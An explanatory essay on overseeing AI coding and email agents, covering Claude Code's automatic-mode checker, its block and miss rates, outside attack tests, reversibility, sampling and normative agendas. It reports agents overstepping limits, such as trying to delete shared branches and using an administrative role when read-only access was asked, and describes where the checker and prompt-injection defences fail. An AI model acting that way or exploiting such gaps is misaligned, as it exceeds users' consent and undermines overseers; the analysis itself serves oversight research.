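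Approving a plan replaces hundreds of small decisions with one, and the user can check the plan against their own aims. But the agent may treat that approval as covering steps the user never considered. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The user had agreed to the goal but not to that way of reaching it. A plan would protect users better if it listed every irreversible step and if approval covered only the listed steps.

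### How Claude Code's automatic mode decides

Claude Code's automatic mode combines fixed limits, reversible actions and an automated check. How it treats an action depends mainly on what the action could damage.

| What the agent tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read or search files | The action runs without a check |
| Edit files inside the project | The action runs without a check, because the developer can see and reverse it later |
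| Run commands, fetch web pages, change files elsewhere | A second AI model checks the action first |
| Send code or secrets, such as passwords, to an outside destination | The checker always refuses |

The last row has no exceptions, so a user who wants to send the data must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. An organisation can add actions to the forbidden list. The checker also blocks actions that would destroy data, weaken security, use credentials the agent happened to find, or bypass someone else's review. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the checker stopped the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

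The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case more carefully in the second. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

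The agent usually keeps working after a block. It receives the reason and looks for a safer route, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or shuts down if it is running with no user to ask.

This rule spares people many false alarms. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic reports, the checker would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones. A person who had to review every block would find most were mistakes, and might soon start approving the blocked actions without checking them, too.

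But the rule does not reliably send hard cases to a person. It brings someone in when an agent keeps running into its limits. If the checker wrongly allows an action, that action goes ahead without anyone being asked. When Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Approving plans is risky for the same reason, since the approval can be stretched to cover actions the user did not agree to.

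### Do fewer sessions end in serious harm?

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. The sessions came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. An AI model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant a score of 7 or more, such as for deleting rows from a live database. Automatic mode also had a lower rate of harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

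Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised trial. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. More experienced users may also have preferred automatic mode.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automatic ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions to rule out this effect. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids the problem because every tester saw a dangerous command, but it measured detection rather than harm in real work.

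Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It calls switching to automatic mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully. It argues that the checker does better than a typical person clicking through prompts, but this is a modest standard given how badly the testers did.

### Who checks the checker?

One objection to automating approval is that it only moves the problem. If people cannot vouch for an agent's actions, it is hard to see how they can vouch for the software that approves them, and a third system to check that software would also need checking.

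The best reply to the objection that every checker needs another checker is that testing a checker is much easier than doing its job. A person approving live commands has a few seconds for each, doesn't know the right answer and gets tired. A tester can take weeks, use cases where she already knows the right answer, and repeat the test after every update. She only has to measure how often the checker is wrong and decide whether that rate is acceptable, not judge each action. The chain of checkers can therefore end with a person who has a manageable task.

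Outside testers can make this more convincing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of those that got past the checker. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this rate does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

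A second outside test provides little evidence of how much protection automatic mode adds. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models by hiding instructions in material the models read, and none succeeded in automatic mode. But without automatic mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result.

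The reply's main weakness is the source of its test cases. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore misses overreach that nobody noticed, and as fewer people approve actions by hand, there will be fewer refusals to learn from. The checker and the agent are also both Claude models, so they may share blind spots. Hiding the agent's explanations prevents it from persuading the checker, but doesn't change how the checker was trained. A company could reduce both problems by paying a few people to read a selection of actions closely. These readers would directly protect few sessions, but they would supply test cases that the software had not chosen.

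### Undoing mistakes later

Edits inside a project don't go through the check because developers use version control, software that stores earlier versions of every file. A developer can read the finished change as a whole, when its purpose is easier to see than in any single edit. If something is wrong, they can restore the old version.

This works only if someone reads the change and can undo any damage it causes. Restoring a file, for example, does not undo the leak of a password. A mistake can also become harder to reverse the longer it remains, because other work comes to depend on it.

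Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the circumstances. A command that discards recent edits does harm only if the developer hasn't saved them elsewhere, so Anthropic gives the checker the project's current state before such a command runs. It also has the checker consider whether an upload's destination is private or public. The benefits office has to make similar distinctions. It can usually correct a small underpayment with the next payment, but reversing a wrong refusal will not help a family that has already lost its home.

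### What a sample can find

When there are too many results to review, somebody can read a random sample. If a share p of the outputs contains an error, the chance that a sample of n outputs contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the reviewer needs this to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error in 1% of outputs, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so she must check 299.

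| Error rate | Outputs to check for a 95% chance of seeing one error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of outputs she needs to check is roughly three divided by the error rate. These figures assume that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 60% of them, she needs to check 498 outputs to find an error that occurs in 1% of outputs.

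Suppose the benefits office sends 10,000 letters a month, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer reads a sample of 299. She will find about three of the wrong ones. The other 97 claimants get no direct help, but if all three errors concern people in hostels, she has probably found a common cause, and fixing it will help next month's claimants. Sampling suits errors that are frequent, have a fixable cause, and do limited harm before anyone finds them.

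Sampling fails for rare, severe errors. If one of the 10,000 letters would make a family homeless, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read 9,500 letters, so sampling would save her little work. She would also be too late to prevent the harm unless the office held the letters until she had finished.

The office could instead identify the 200 letters a month that might lead to somebody losing their home, have her read every one before it goes out, and check a sample of the rest. That would use her time much better than reading 200 letters at random. But the office would have to know in advance which letters are dangerous, so a severe error in a letter that looks trivial could still get through.

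### Writing an agenda for an agent

Sampling single actions can also miss harm that builds up over many of them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles her email, at dozens of items an hour. Whenever the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a clash with another appointment. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on her own students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern, but she could read any one refusal without noticing it.

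Philosophers distinguish between proximal reasons, which bear on the action at hand ("Tuesday at ten is taken"), and distal reasons, which are broader plans, values and duties ("I am responsible for my students"). An agent can respond perfectly to the first kind and ignore the second. Baum and colleagues argue that the person in charge should therefore write her distal reasons down before the agent starts, which is their way of meeting the tracking condition for meaningful human control. They call the result a normative agenda. It contains:

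- the purposes of the work, and which has priority when they conflict;
- boundaries on what the agent may do, with which data and with whom;
- considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
- triggers for handing a decision back, such as uncertainty, high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or a gradual drift in its behaviour.

The professor might tell the agent to keep unpublished manuscripts private, to give students priority over journalists, and to ask her before declining the same student twice. After a week, she looks for patterns in what it did. If she discovers a commitment she had never thought to write down, she adds it to the agenda. Baum and colleagues see oversight as essentially this repeated cycle.

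The cycle also requires software that lets her state reasons that can have exceptions, keeps records she can compare with the agenda, and puts her revisions into effect reliably and promptly. Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk system cannot do this, an organisation should wait until one can.

Claude Code's automatic mode has boundaries and a trigger, but the trigger would not help here because it counts blocked actions, and each refusal the professor's agent sent was acceptable by itself. She would need a trigger based on what the agent did over the whole week.

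The account is a philosophical argument, and nobody has yet tested whether people can keep such a cycle going. An acknowledged weakness is that the cycle will fail in practice if the person gets no support or time for it. The account covers only one person in charge of one or more agents, not groups of agents that negotiate with each other or agents that several people direct.

### Is it still control if nobody foresaw the situation?

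Suppose the professor wrote a sensible agenda and reviewed it conscientiously, but the agent still leaks a confidential manuscript through a kind of exchange that nobody had anticipated. Baum and colleagues hold that she is answerable for the leak, meaning that she owes the people affected an explanation, not that she deserves blame. If the agent ignored an adequate agenda, its provider is answerable too, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

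Another philosopher, Shoemaker, argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. The professor had no such opportunity at the moment of the leak. Baum and colleagues reply that she had one earlier, because she could take precautions against leaks in general. They accept that luck still plays a part, since two people might write equally careful agendas and only one might encounter the case that both left out. On their view, this bad luck is not itself a fault, but it gives the professor more to explain.

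This is a good argument about who owes an explanation, but people can owe an explanation for things they didn't control. A dog's owner, for example, has to answer for a bite that nobody could have predicted.

Whether limits still give the professor control depends on what the agent does in a case they don't cover. If it applies her general reason for protecting unpublished work, her judgement shapes the outcome even though she never imagined the case. If it notices that the case is unfamiliar and hands it back, she can decide. But if it carries on because no rule forbids the exchange, she controlled only the decision to use the agent and the terms she gave it.

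An organisation can make that last outcome less likely by listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. The overnight benefits run works this way, so a surprise there usually causes a delay rather than a wrong refusal. This approach makes more work for the staff. An agent with an open-ended task cannot work from such a short list and has to judge whether a situation is new. Control through limits is weakest in this case, because the person relies on the agent to recognise what she failed to foresee.

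Baum and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which agendas, logs and review meetings are only for show. They say their requirements make this easier to detect but do not prevent it. A more direct safeguard would be to test the agent in staged situations that its agenda omits and count how often it stops.

### Managing agents as a job

Setting limits, writing agendas and testing checkers all take time. Anthropic's report *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift among its staff towards "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, dates the rise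 to between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

The figure is a share of sessions, so it does not mean that staff spend 22% of their working time managing agents. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the report, explains that an automated classifier sorted 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Meta-work included planning and reviewing for other agents, but also writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting how a team works, so some of the sessions counted involved no supervision of an agent.

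Even so, the share is growing because agents can produce more work than a person can review. By August 2026, agents that employees ran directly were working six hours for every hour worked by staff. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that a person in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read one week's output from their agents, and a week has only 168. Staff have responded by building dashboards, having agents review each other's work, and using one agent to sort the requests that others send.

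Agents still spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein points out that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and people may be thinking during some of those pauses. The agents' requests are a clearer problem. One engineer compared the agents to a child who asks for help with a juice box as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger. Referring only hard cases to people will not save much attention if the agents cannot tell which cases are urgent.

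In Sheridan's terms, these employees are doing more planning and teaching, and building tools to do some of their monitoring. The figures show where their effort goes, not whether they have better control. As some reassurance about quality, Park reports that code written by agents was deleted or reversed no more often than code the same people wrote by hand in the same month and part of the project. But people reverse only the mistakes they notice. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, and it has not published the underlying data.

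The same report found that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, while hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Hochstein objects that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. People learn to recognise a dangerous command or a poorly chosen limit largely by doing the work that agents now do. A company that hires few beginners may therefore struggle later to find anyone qualified to set the limits.
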